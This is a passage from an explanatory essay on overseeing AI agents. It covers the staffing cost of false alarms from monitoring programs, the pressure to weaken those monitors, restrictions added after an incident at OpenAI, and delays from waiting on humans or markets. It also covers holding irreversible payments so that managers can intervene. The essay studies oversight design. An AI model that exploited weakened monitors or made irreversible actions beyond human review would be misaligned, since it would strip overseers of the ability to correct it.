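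False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a day and the monitoring program wrongly stops one in 10,000, or 100 a day. If a person needs an hour to clear each false alarm, the company needs 12 or 13 people working eight-hour days just to restart work that was never a problem. The company will be tempted to make the program less sensitive, which would let more real incidents through.

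A rule also covers only the cases its writers anticipated. The July incident at OpenAI led to new restrictions, which suggests that the earlier ones had not been enough. When an institution faces something new, it has to gather evidence and decide again, and its response time may rise from seconds to weeks.

### What agents have to wait for

Agents also lose time waiting for people. Suppose an agent that works at ten times human speed is given a task that would take a researcher six hours. The agent needs only 36 minutes of working time, but halfway through, at 6 p.m., it asks the researcher a question and has to wait until 9 a.m. the next day for the answer. The task takes 15.6 hours from start to finish, 2.6 times as long as the researcher's six hours of work. Researchers who are at their desks presumably answer much faster.

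Physical processes and markets impose waits that faster agents cannot shorten. Anthropic's agents found their enzyme system in 21 hours, but finding out what it does takes laboratory work. An agent that decides on a Friday night to sell shares on an exchange has to wait until trading opens on Monday, and one that orders equipment has to wait for the supplier to deliver it.

These waits also give people time to respond. Suppose an agent in a company's purchasing department places a wrong order at midnight for delivery in three days. A manager who notices at nine in the morning can still cancel it, whether the agent took two minutes or two hours to place it. If the agent instead makes a payment that the bank completes immediately and can't reverse, the manager is nine hours too late. A rule that holds large payments until the morning would help much more than a faster manager.
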